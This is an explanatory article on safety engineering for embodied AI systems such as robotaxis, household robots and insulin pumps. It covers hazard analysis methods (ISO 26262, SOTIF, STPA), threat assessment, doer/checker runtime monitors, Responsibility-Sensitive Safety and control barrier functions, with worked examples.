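# Safety engineering of embodied AI systems

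## What embodied AI systems are and the basic terms of safety engineering

An embodied AI system is a machine with sensors and actuators (motors, brakes, pumps) whose physical actions depend on a machine-learning component, which is software fitted to data rather than written rule by rule. Safety engineering is the older discipline of working out how a machine could hurt someone and making that harm less likely or less severe. In the abstract of a KTH Digital Futures seminar, *Re-imagining Safety Engineering for Embodied AI Systems* (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University lists robotaxis, smart medical devices and household robots as examples already in use. A robotaxi carries passengers through city traffic without a driver. A household robot fetches and tidies around people who aren't trained to work near machines. An insulin pump that sets its own doses acts inside its user's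 body.

The term "embodied AI" is newer than the machines it describes. *Embodied AI* (2025) treats the field as a continuation of robotics and the term as partly a marketing device. Definitions also vary in breadth. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adopts one that covers any system that exchanges energy and information with its surroundings for a purpose, which, read literally, includes a thermostat. The narrower definition above requires a learned component, because that is what causes the new difficulties. It therefore excludes pumps that adjust doses using a formula engineers wrote by hand.

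### From sensor to actuator

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 25 mph when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) take measurements many times a second. Perception software, mostly neural networks, turns these into a list of objects, so that a patch of pixels and a cluster of laser returns become a single entry for a pedestrian 20 metres away, crossing at walking pace. Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning software compares the car's possible trajectories and selects one, in this case braking hard in its lane. Control software converts that trajectory into a brake command, which the brake actuators carry out. Roboticists call this pattern "sense-understand-decide-act", the phrase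 used in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024).

Some rough arithmetic shows why each link matters. If the whole chain takes 0.3 seconds and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 12 metres, with nearly 8 to spare. If the perception software takes one second longer to register a half-hidden pedestrian, the car reaches them at roughly 16 mph, even though the brakes work equally well.

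A chain of separate modules also lets investigators identify which module failed. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that ran into the back of a long articulated bus. The sensors had detected the rear half of the bus, but the tracking software was following the front half and disregarded the rest.

Developers are now merging these modules. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single neural network that takes in camera images and a natural-language instruction, such as "put the mug in the dishwasher", and outputs motor commands for the robot's arm and gripper. It repeats this as new images arrive. Perception, prediction and planning all happen inside one set of learned parameters, so the network does not have to produce a list of objects along the way, and an engineer investigating a broken mug may have no tracker output to examine.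 In *Embodied AI in Action*, a white paper from an automotive engineering congress, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) report a general move toward such end-to-end designs. They say the designs are computationally efficient but less interpretable, and therefore need more testing and validation after development.

The insulin pump runs the same kind of loop far more slowly. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, a model forecasts how the level will change, and a small motor, the actuator, delivers a dose. The big difference is that no one can remove the insulin from the body once it is delivered, whereas a car can release its brakes a moment after applying them.

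### Hazard, risk and failure

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. For example, a household robot carrying a pan of boiling water is in a hazardous state even if everyone is in another room. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a pump that often causes mild dizziness and a pump that very rarely causes a coma may need equally serious attention. Engineers can reduce some risks to very low levels. According to the National Academies, the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight every day would, on average, have a fatal accident once in about 25,000 years.

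A failure is a fault in some part of the system, such as a worn component or a software bug. A robotaxi's lidar might go dead, for example, or a pump's motor might stick. For a long time, automotive safety engineers mostly meant failures like these when they spoke of danger. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, ties hazards to "malfunctioning behaviour". Koopman and Widen point out that it implicitly assumes a vehicle will be safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly.

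That assumption fails when the intended design is itself incomplete. A functional insufficiency is unsafe behaviour that occurs even though nothing is broken, because the specification or the performance is inadequate. In *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an interview on the Embedded podcast, Koopman gives a partly hypothetical example of a bad specification. A rental scooter is required to brake when the rider has not paid, but not to check first whether it is moving. Code without bugs can still throw riders onto the road. As an example of insufficient performance, Koopman and Widen imagine a vision system that fails to detect a construction worker dressed in yellow because it was trained on too few images of people in yellow clothing. The yellow clothing is what ISO 21448, the companion standard, calls a triggering condition, meaning the specific circumstance that exposes the insufficiency.

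Engineers limit such surprises by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend the system to work. A robotaxi's ODD might be limited to certain mapped streets, speeds below a set limit, and weather without heavy rain. When the system leaves its ODD or otherwise cannot continue, it should try to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being stopped at the roadside with the hazard lights on.

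What counts as "minimal" depends on the surroundings. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Many such incidents involve no crash, as when a vehicle stops to avoid a collision and blocks a fire engine. According to Koopman and Widen, nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents harmed a person, but delaying an ambulance is a risk even if it doesn't appear in crash data. Stopping is even less suitable for the other two machines. A robot that freezes while gripping the boiling pan leaves a hazard in the kitchen, and a pump that shuts off leaves a person with diabetes without insulin.

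### The safety cycle

Classical safety engineering repeats a cycle of five activities, which Koopman and Widen list as hazard analysis, risk assessment, risk mitigation, validation and field feedback.

1. Hazard analysis: the team asks what could go wrong and writes down "brake engages at speed".
2. Risk assessment: the team estimates how often that would happen and how badly it would injure a rider.
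3. Mitigation: the team changes the design until the risk is acceptable. The change need not be in software. A brake that is physically too weak to throw a rider removes the problem whatever the payment system does.
4. Validation: the team gathers evidence, from tests and analysis, that the finished scooter is safe in actual use.
5. Field feedback: injury reports and near misses go back to the people who wrote the hazard list.

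The assessed risk determines how much safety work is required. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and controllability (how likely a person is to avert the harm). These ratings determine how rigorous the mitigation must be. General industrial practice uses four safety integrity levels. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of the lowest level and fly-by-wire aircraft controls as an example of the highest.

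Several standards specify parts of this cycle for particular machines. Committees revise them every few years, so a project team has to confirm which edition of a standard is in force before relying on it.

| Standard | Edition described | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Road vehicles: harm from malfunctioning electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Road vehicles: harm from functional insufficiencies, with nothing broken |
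| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Road vehicles: safety of components that use AI |
| UL 4600 | 2023 (first issued 2020) | Autonomous vehicles: the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the whole system is acceptably safe |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 | Personal care robots, including mobile robots that do household tasks |
| ISO 14971 | 2019 | Medical devices: risk management over the life of the device |

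Koopman compares UL 4600 favourably with the other standards, but he originated it. The older standards are poorly suited to learned components. The National Academies report that many current safety standards do not directly address machine learning, and that some prohibit certain uses of it.

### A component without a complete specification

Conventional safety engineering assumes that someone can write down what each part of a system must do. Engineers often draw the process as a V, with requirements, design and code going down one side and tests going up the other. The tests check each part against the requirements or design document that specifies it. For example, a tester can measure whether a brake controller responds within the required 50 milliseconds.

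Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a pedestrian detector. Its developers collect labelled images, define a loss function (a score for the errors the network makes on those images) and adjust millions or billions of parameters to lower that score. The examples take the place of a specification, and gaps in them are hard to find because there is no list to check them against. Troubitsyna and colleagues, reporting on a week of discussion among safety and machine-learning specialists, say that mapping between requirements about the meaning of a scene and the collections of pixels a network processes is an open challenge.

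Image-recognition networks also have much higher error rates than critical conventional subsystems. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, whereas critical conventional subsystems can have failure rates below one in a billion. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts errors per image and the second, in the industrial standard behind it, counts dangerous failures per hour. A car that misses a pedestrian in one frame may well detect the same person in the next. But errors from one network tend to cluster, because whatever caused the miss, such as yellow clothing, is still there a tenth of a second later. Repeated looks therefore close only part of the gap.

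Only part of the missing specification seems unavoidable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that developers largely abandoned traditional requirements work because they came to see machine learning as an entirely new kind of software engineering. That seems right about the system as a whole. A team using neural networks can still write requirements such as "never brake harder than this with a standing rider" or "never deliver more than this much insulin in an hour", and a conventional program can enforce them. Troubitsyna and colleagues report successful experiments in formally verifying (proving mathematically) properties of decision-making and path-planning components, though they think it unlikely that anyone will manage to model neural networks that way. The part that is hard to specify is narrower, namely what a pedestrian looks like in every posture and every light.

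### A machine without an operator

The classical cycle also relied on a person, often implicitly. Pilots are supposed to stay out of weather that their aircraft cannot handle, so designers could limit their safety claims to suitable weather and leave enforcement to the pilot. Koopman and Widen argue that without a person, the machine must enforce its own limits. This is especially hard for a learned component, because a network cannot reliably flag an input unlike anything in its training data. In an example from Koopman and Widen, a large building is on fire a few blocks ahead. A human driver sees the smoke and takes another street, while a robotaxi that does not understand the scene drives on into the path of the fire engines.

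Operators also refuse misuse. A taxi driver will not set off with a passenger half out of the door, and a nurse will question a dose that makes no sense. Without an operator, designers have to anticipate the misuse and build in the refusal. The controllability rating in ISO 26262 has a similar problem when a car has no driver, since it gives credit for a driver who might avert the harm.

Koopman uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human supervisor whose practical role is to absorb the blame when the automation errs, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he argues that the law has not caught up, because negligence claims apply to people. When no person counts as the driver, he says, a victim must bring a product liability case, which is expensive, difficult and more likely to fail. Koopman is a persistent critic of the robotaxi industry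 and says he is not a lawyer. Regardless of who is right about the law, a developer can no longer dismiss a crash as driver error and leave the design unchanged.

People have not vanished altogether. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, a household robot has an owner, and a pump has a wearer. Most of them can help only once the machine has signalled a problem or the harm has become visible, which is a weaker protection than an attentive person at the controls. (Human drivers are often inattentive, of course, and Koopman and Widen concede that people make every kind of mistake that robotaxis have made.)

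The five activities are still relevant. Li and colleagues report that the safety engineers on their panel wanted to keep hazard analysis and traceable requirements, and to extend them to cover dependence on data, probabilistic behaviour and performance that drifts over time. Doing that takes an unusual mix of knowledge. Koopman says anyone building such systems needs a basic grounding in safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and human-computer interaction. These areas overlap. For example, a small, deliberate change to an image of a school bus led AlexNet, a well-known early vision network, to label it an ostrich. An attacker could exploit this machine-learning weakness, and on a road it would be a hazard. Yet the National Academies found minimal interaction between the machine-learning and safety communities. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James,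 2026), a trade-press report of a conference talk, describes Koopman's complaint about a widespread belief that testing by itself produces safety.

Koopman's seminar abstract divides the subject into three questions: how to design for safety, how to evaluate it, and how to judge whether a particular system is acceptably safe. Engineers can do most of the work on design and evaluation. Judging acceptability requires deciding how much risk is tolerable, and the National Academies say engineers, companies, regulators and the public should decide this together. The tolerable level can also change over time. For example, the Wright brothers accepted risks in flight that airline passengers would not accept now.

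## How hazards are identified and turned into safety requirements

A team can only mitigate hazards that someone has written down, so the rest of the safety cycle depends on the hazard list. Engineers using ISO 26262 build the list from malfunctions. Those using ISO 21448 look for situations that a working system handles badly, and those using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examine the commands that people and machines send one another. All three methods produce requirements, which are testable statements of what the system must or must not do.

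### Rating malfunctions under ISO 26262

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, reports an ISO 26262 analysis of software that steers a car to keep it in its lane. The team listed 24 functions and applied seven guide words to each, a technique called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). For the function "calculate the steering needed to return to the path", the guide word "more than intended" gives a car that steers too hard, and "incorrect direction" gives one that steers out of its lane. The team identified 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could endanger the vehicle. They merged these with the results of a separate systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to get five vehicle-level hazards.

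The next step is to rate each hazard in a range of driving situations. Becker and colleagues used 48, which combined speed, road type, driver manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians. Each situation gets three ratings:

| Rating | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure (E) | E0: incredible | E4: high probability, such as over 10 percent of operating time |
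| Controllability (C) | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

A lookup table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Hazards below A are labelled QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality processes are enough. When all three ratings are 1 or above, the table is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

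Suppose the system steers too little at highway speed and the car drifts toward a solid roadside object. The severity is S3 and the exposure is E4. An attentive driver can steer back (C1), so the three numbers add up to 8 and the level is B. If the driver is looking at a phone, controllability becomes C3 and the level D. The team keeps the worst level found in any situation and attaches it to a safety goal, which here is to prevent insufficient steering that lets the car leave its lane.

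Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard on rating controllability for highly automated vehicles, some of which have no steering wheel. They therefore assigned C3 to every hazard in vehicles that drive themselves without a human fallback. That is the cautious choice, but it turns controllability into a constant, and the ratings then carry less information. With an attentive driver, one of the five hazards rated D and the other four rated B. With no driver, all five rated D, so the level no longer helped to separate them. (The standard also counts passengers and bystanders among the people who might avert the harm, so a team could in principle claim credit for a pedestrian who jumps clear. It would be hard to defend that in public.)

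A third edition of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, is in preparation. Work on Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, began in October 2024, according to DIN's project page. Part 6, which covers software, is a draft open to comments from ISO's members. Medical device makers instead work under ISO 14971, which defines risk only by probability and severity.

### Searching for triggering conditions under ISO 21448

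Nothing has to malfunction for a car to miss a construction worker in yellow clothing. ISO 21448, usually known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers such cases. Engineers go through the sensors and algorithms asking what each handles poorly, and through the operational design domain asking what the car will meet there. Where the answers overlap, they have a candidate triggering condition. SOTIF sorts the resulting scenarios into four areas:

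| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The scenario with the worker in yellow starts in area 3, because the car would fail to detect him and nobody knows it. When a test crew discovers the failure, the scenario moves to area 2. Engineers can then retrain the network, add a second kind of sensor, or keep the car out of roadworks. They also write a requirement, for instance that the car must detect a standing adult at 40 metres whatever the person is wearing. Once tests show that the car meets the requirement, the scenario moves to area 1. A scenario with a worker in purple belongs in area 4 if the network would detect him but nobody has checked. It is harmless, but the team can't count it as evidence that the car is safe.

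The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. A team can list everything in area 2 but not in area 3, and estimating the size of area 3 is a statistical problem for testing. Koopman and Widen note that the standard calls for repeated rounds of experiment, yet rests on the assumption that developers can make the specification complete enough before deployment. This assumption is much more plausible for a shuttle on one fixed route than for a robotaxi in a whole city.

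*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo separates architectural, behavioural and in-service operational hazards. The analysis covers the whole ride-hailing service, including dispatching, roadside help and remote assistance. An analysis limited to the vehicle could miss a bad handover between the car and one of these teams.

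### STPA and a robot carrying tea

STPA assumes that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to shut off the descent engines when sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, so the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The engineers had expected these false signals but had left them out of the software requirements.

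The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what sends commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the contexts in which each command, or its absence, would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each of those unsafe control actions could come about.

As an illustration, suppose a woman in her kitchen tells a household robot to take a mug of tea to her father in the living room, where a toddler is playing. The main loss is injury to a person. (Failing to deliver the tea could count as a loss too, since stakeholders may include anything they value.) Three hazards could lead to an injury:

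- H1: hot tea spills near a person.
- H2: a hot drink stands within the toddler's reach.
- H3: the robot strikes or pushes someone.

"The gripper fails" does not belong on the list of hazards because it is a cause. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving causes until later, since naming some early makes it easy to overlook others.

The control loop looks like this:

- **Controller:** the robot's software, which selects the commands.
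- **Control actions:** drive, stop and open the gripper.
- **Controlled process:** the robot's body, the mug and the tea.
- **Feedback:** camera images, wheel speed and the force on the gripper.
- **Process model:** the software's current estimate of where the toddler and the father are, how full the mug is, and whether the father has hold of it.

The woman sits above this loop because she gives the instruction and can call "stop", but she can't see the toddler from the kitchen. Drawing the diagram is enough to show that she has the authority to intervene but no feedback on when to do so.

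A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The bracketed labels in the table link each unsafe control action to its hazards, and each requirement comes from inverting the unsafe behaviour.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The robot does not stop when the toddler runs toward it. [H1, H3] | The robot must be stationary before the toddler is within half a metre of the mug. |
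| Present in the wrong context | The robot opens its gripper to leave the mug on a low table. [H2] | The robot must not leave a hot drink where the toddler can reach it, even on instruction. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The robot opens its gripper before the father has a firm hold. [H1] | The robot must release the mug only after an adult is supporting its weight. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The robot keeps driving after the mug is within the father's reach. [H1, H3] | The robot must stop driving once the father can reach the mug. |

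The method can find hazards that a search for malfunctions could easily miss, such as a robot leaving the mug on the low table. The robot may be doing exactly what someone told it to do, with every motor and sensor working.

Calculating the stopping distance shows that the requirement to stop conflicts with keeping the tea in the mug. Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and brakes gently, at 0.5 metres per second squared, to avoid spilling. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it needs 1.3 seconds and 0.4 metres to stop. A toddler running at 1.5 metres per second covers almost 2 metres in that time. With the half-metre margin added, the robot has to start braking when the toddler is nearly 3 metres away. In a small living room, the toddler will be that close most of the time. Harder braking would shorten the distance but spill the tea. The team has to resolve this in the design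 by slowing the robot down or changing the mug.

In step 4, analysts look for causes. The robot might fail to stop because its camera points above a sitting child's head, or because the tracking software deletes the toddler from the process model when he crawls behind an armchair, leaving the model with an empty room. A correct stop command can also have no effect, for example when the wheels slide on a wet floor. The robot might release the mug too early because the force sensor correctly registers a pull, but it is the toddler who is pulling. Each scenario adds a more specific requirement, such as keeping a child who has gone out of view in the process model until a camera shows that he has left the room.

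Engineers cannot read the process model of a vision-language-action model by inspecting its network. The analysis is still useful because it specifies what information the robot needs before it releases the mug, and engineers can test whether the robot has it or add a separate check.

### Deliberate interference

Someone tampering with the robot could cause the same unsafe control actions. Automotive engineers handle this through threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which the vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out. The team lists the assets worth protecting, such as the integrity of the stop command. It describes the damage that compromising each asset would cause and rates the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy. It then considers who or what could cause that damage and by what route, and rates the feasibility of each route based on the time, expertise,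 access and equipment required. The team combines impact and feasibility into a risk value and decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

For the tea robot, the TARA could begin with the STPA table. "The robot does not stop when the toddler runs toward it" is a damage scenario whether the cause is a weak camera or an intruder. One requirement might be that the robot stops whenever it loses a trustworthy connection to its safety sensors. Likelihood has to be treated differently, because the exposure rating assumes that dangerous situations arise by chance, whereas an attacker can wait for one or create it. The feasibility of an attack is therefore the better measure, though it can rise quickly once someone publishes a tool for it. Security researchers have found flaws in home robots, so this part of the analysis also matters outside cars.

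Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is still applied unevenly to learned components. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) cites one study that applied TARA to a self-driving vehicle's perception, including attacks on traffic signs, and another that rated AI security risks without completing a TARA.

### How the methods compare

Becker and colleagues analyzed one lane-centering system with HAZOP, STPA, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers examine how each part could fail. Because they applied all three techniques to the same system, their study is unusually useful for comparison.

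| Technique | What the team counted |
|---|---|
| HAZOP | 153 malfunctions, 113 of them hazardous |
| FMEA | 53 failure modes, 211 potential faults |
| STPA | 48 unsafe control actions, 1,005 causal factors |

The two methods count different things, so STPA's total of 1,005 does not mean it is five times as thorough as FMEA. About 60 percent of the 1,005 were external disturbances or hazardous interactions with other vehicle components, the kinds of causes STPA is meant to find, and only 29 were software errors.

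Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that older techniques found, plus many more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and their handbook gives no figures for these comparisons. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that STPA captures hazards from interactions, but that it takes expertise and generates many scenarios that are hard to rank. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement was made in hindsight and concerns the reliability of an online service, so it applies only loosely to robots.

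Combining several hazard analysis methods seems sensible because they have different starting points. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) draws on both HAZOP and STPA for a robot that assists with breast X-rays.

### Language models as assistants

Much of this work is going through long checklists, which makes it an obvious task for language models. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them for steps 3 and 4. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at exploring the checklist of unsafe control actions, though this is the developers' own impression.

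For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers had produced in industrial projects and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them. All the cases concerned one malfunction, a car that applies drive force when it shouldn't. Each model received a driving scenario and three worked examples, and had to describe the hazard and rate the risk.

The models were very good at naming the people in danger, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 with the standard prompt, but they were bad at rating the hazards. Their best score for the ASIL was 0.261 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common levels equal weight. A few simple hand-written rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Wu and colleagues describe the hazard narratives as plausible, but the best score for matching the experts' chain of events was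 only 0.2, partly because models left out details such as a downhill road.

Much of the error came from rating controllability. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing. The experts rated this C1, giving ASIL B, while the model chose C3, giving ASIL D. Overrating a hazard leads to extra work, but underrating one is more worrying. When the models were asked to write out their reasoning first, the share of ASIL A to C cases they wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 percent. A team that trusted those ratings would drop real hazards from its safety work. For now, the evidence supports using language models to suggest entries for the hazard list, with engineers doing the rating.

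Hazard-analysis tools also need to be analysed for hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool built on a language model and finds hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved validation errors.

### Why no list is provably complete

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this claim covers only the categories. An analyst can still miss entries within them, because each one requires thinking of a command and the context that makes it unsafe. Becker and colleagues say that their 153 malfunctions are not exhaustive, and that the number depends on how the team defines the system, how it interprets the guide words, and the analyst's judgement. SOTIF also accounts for incomplete identification by including a separate area for unknown hazards.

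A second team or a different method can reveal gaps in a list. If they find nothing new, that offers some reassurance, but both analyses may have missed the same thing. The tea robot's analysis, for example, does not include a dog. "The robot does not stop when a dog runs under it" would fit in the first row of the table, but someone has to think of the dog first.

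## Designing the system so that a wrong decision does not cause harm

A hazard list can't protect people from hazards it omits, such as a dog, and a learned planner will sometimes choose badly even in situations that are on the list. Engineers therefore also limit the harm a bad choice can cause. Their main method is to put a simpler program between the planner and the motors, backed by duplicate sensors and a safe way for the machine to abandon its task.

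### The doer and the checker

In a doer/checker design, a complex learned component (the doer) proposes an action, and a much simpler component (the checker) checks it before it reaches the actuators. The checker can pass the action on, correct it, or hand control to a backup. The doer can be an opaque model, such as a vision-language-action model, because the safety argument depends on the checker, which engineers can specify and verify with conventional methods.

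The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has a high-performance controller that engineers do not fully trust, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller is a single fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

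*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls deciding when to switch to the backup the key challenge of the design. The backup needs time and room to work, so the monitor can't wait until the machine is in danger. It has to test whether the backup could still prevent a collision after the next command. The paper's method calculates every position a car could reach in the next few moments, called its reachable set, and does the same for the other vehicles. If the sets overlap, a collision-avoiding controller takes over. Larger sets trigger the switch earlier, so a very cautious monitor will keep interrupting a planner that was driving well.

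The backup doesn't have to be simple if something checks its output too. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs. They prove that this is safe, and in a case study of groups of F-16 aircraft, the checks prevented collisions even though the neural-network controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. In Certified Control, another variant described in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), the main controller must justify each action with a certificate, which the monitor has to approve before the action goes ahead. For a robotaxi, the certificate might point to the lidar returns that show an empty lane.

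### What the checker has to perceive

Suppose a robotaxi's vision network misses a construction worker, and the checker gets its list of objects from the same network. The checker measures the distance to the nearest object on the list, finds enough room and approves the command. The car hits the worker even though the checker's code is correct. A checker that relies on the same vision network as the planner protects only against bad planning, so it needs its own way of detecting what is in front of the car.

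The checker's task is easier than the planner's. It only has to detect whether something solid occupies the space the car needs to stop, not whether that object is a worker, a deer or a mattress. Lidar can often show this without a trained classifier. The checker also needs the car's speed, the braking that the road surface allows, and the condition of its own sensors, because a failed lidar can produce the same empty obstacle list as a clear road.

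Some hazards have no simple check. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a robot that might start a fire by heating a metal bowl in a microwave oven. The robot moves gently and hits nothing, so a checker would have to recognise the metal and the microwave to stop it, and the planner needed a neural network for that sort of perception. Doer/checker designs are much better suited to harms that a sensor can measure directly, so limits on contact force in robots and on dose in insulin pumps are natural checks.

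Checks can also apply to plans rather than movements. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focused on avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable road. Its filter tests whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle complete its mission, which can include keeping out of restricted areas.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

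A checker needs a rule for deciding which commands are safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed one for road traffic called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas built on common-sense rules such as "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken." It aims to ensure that the car never *causes* a crash. No rule can guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop other cars from swerving into it.

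For one car following another, RSS sets a minimum gap by imagining that the lead car brakes hard at the worst moment. The minimum distance is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{lead}}}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most it might accelerate during that time, $a_{\text{own}}$ is the least it will then brake, and $a_{\text{lead}}$ is the hardest that the front car is assumed to brake.

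Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 4 m/s² and the lead car's braking 8 m/s².

- In half a second at 15 m/s, the rear car travels 7.5 m.
- Accelerating during that time adds 0.25 m and brings it to 16 m/s.
- Braking from 16 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 32 m.
- The lead car, meanwhile, travels 14.06 m before it stops, which counts in the rear car's favour.

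The minimum gap is therefore 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 m.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may carry on as before for the response time, but must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. The proof that the rear car never hits the car in front works by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the response leads to a safe gap or a full stop without a collision. If there are several cars nearby, the checker calculates a limit for each one and applies the strictest.

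The proof assumes that the lead car never brakes harder than 8 m/s², but a car that runs into the back of a stationary lorry can stop much faster. If the checker assumes that the lead car could stop dead, the required gap grows to 39.75 m, and in heavy traffic other drivers would keep moving into it. If it assumes that the lead car brakes no harder than the rear car, 11.6 m is enough. The formula doesn't determine which assumption is right, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should settle the values. That seems right, because the choice trades the safety of the people in the car against the flow of other traffic, and a developer has a commercial interest in the shorter gap.

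RSS also assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct. If the sensors overestimate the lead car's speed by 2 m/s, the calculated minimum gap drops to 21.7 m, which is 4 m too short. If they miss the car entirely, RSS does not calculate a gap for it.

### Control barrier functions

RSS is written for roads. Control barrier functions do a similar job for any machine whose motion engineers can describe with equations. The engineer first chooses a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$ that measures the remaining safety margin. The safe set consists of the states with some margin left, or none to spare:

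$$C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

The machine stays in this set if it starts there and every command satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. Even if the machine always uses up its margin as fast as the condition allows, $h$ falls like $e^{-\alpha t}$, which gets closer and closer to zero without ever going below it.

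For a machine whose state changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{planner}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

If the planner's command meets the condition, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends the closest command that does.

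Suppose, for example, that the tea robot is driving straight toward a toddler sitting on the floor at distance $d$, and it must stay at least half a metre away. The margin is $h = d - 0.5$. If the command $u$ is the robot's forward speed, the margin shrinks at that speed, so $dh/dt = -u$. With $\alpha$ set to 1 per second, the condition becomes $u \le d - 0.5$.

| Distance to toddler | Highest speed allowed | Planner asks for | Filter sends |
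|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0.5 m/s | 0 |

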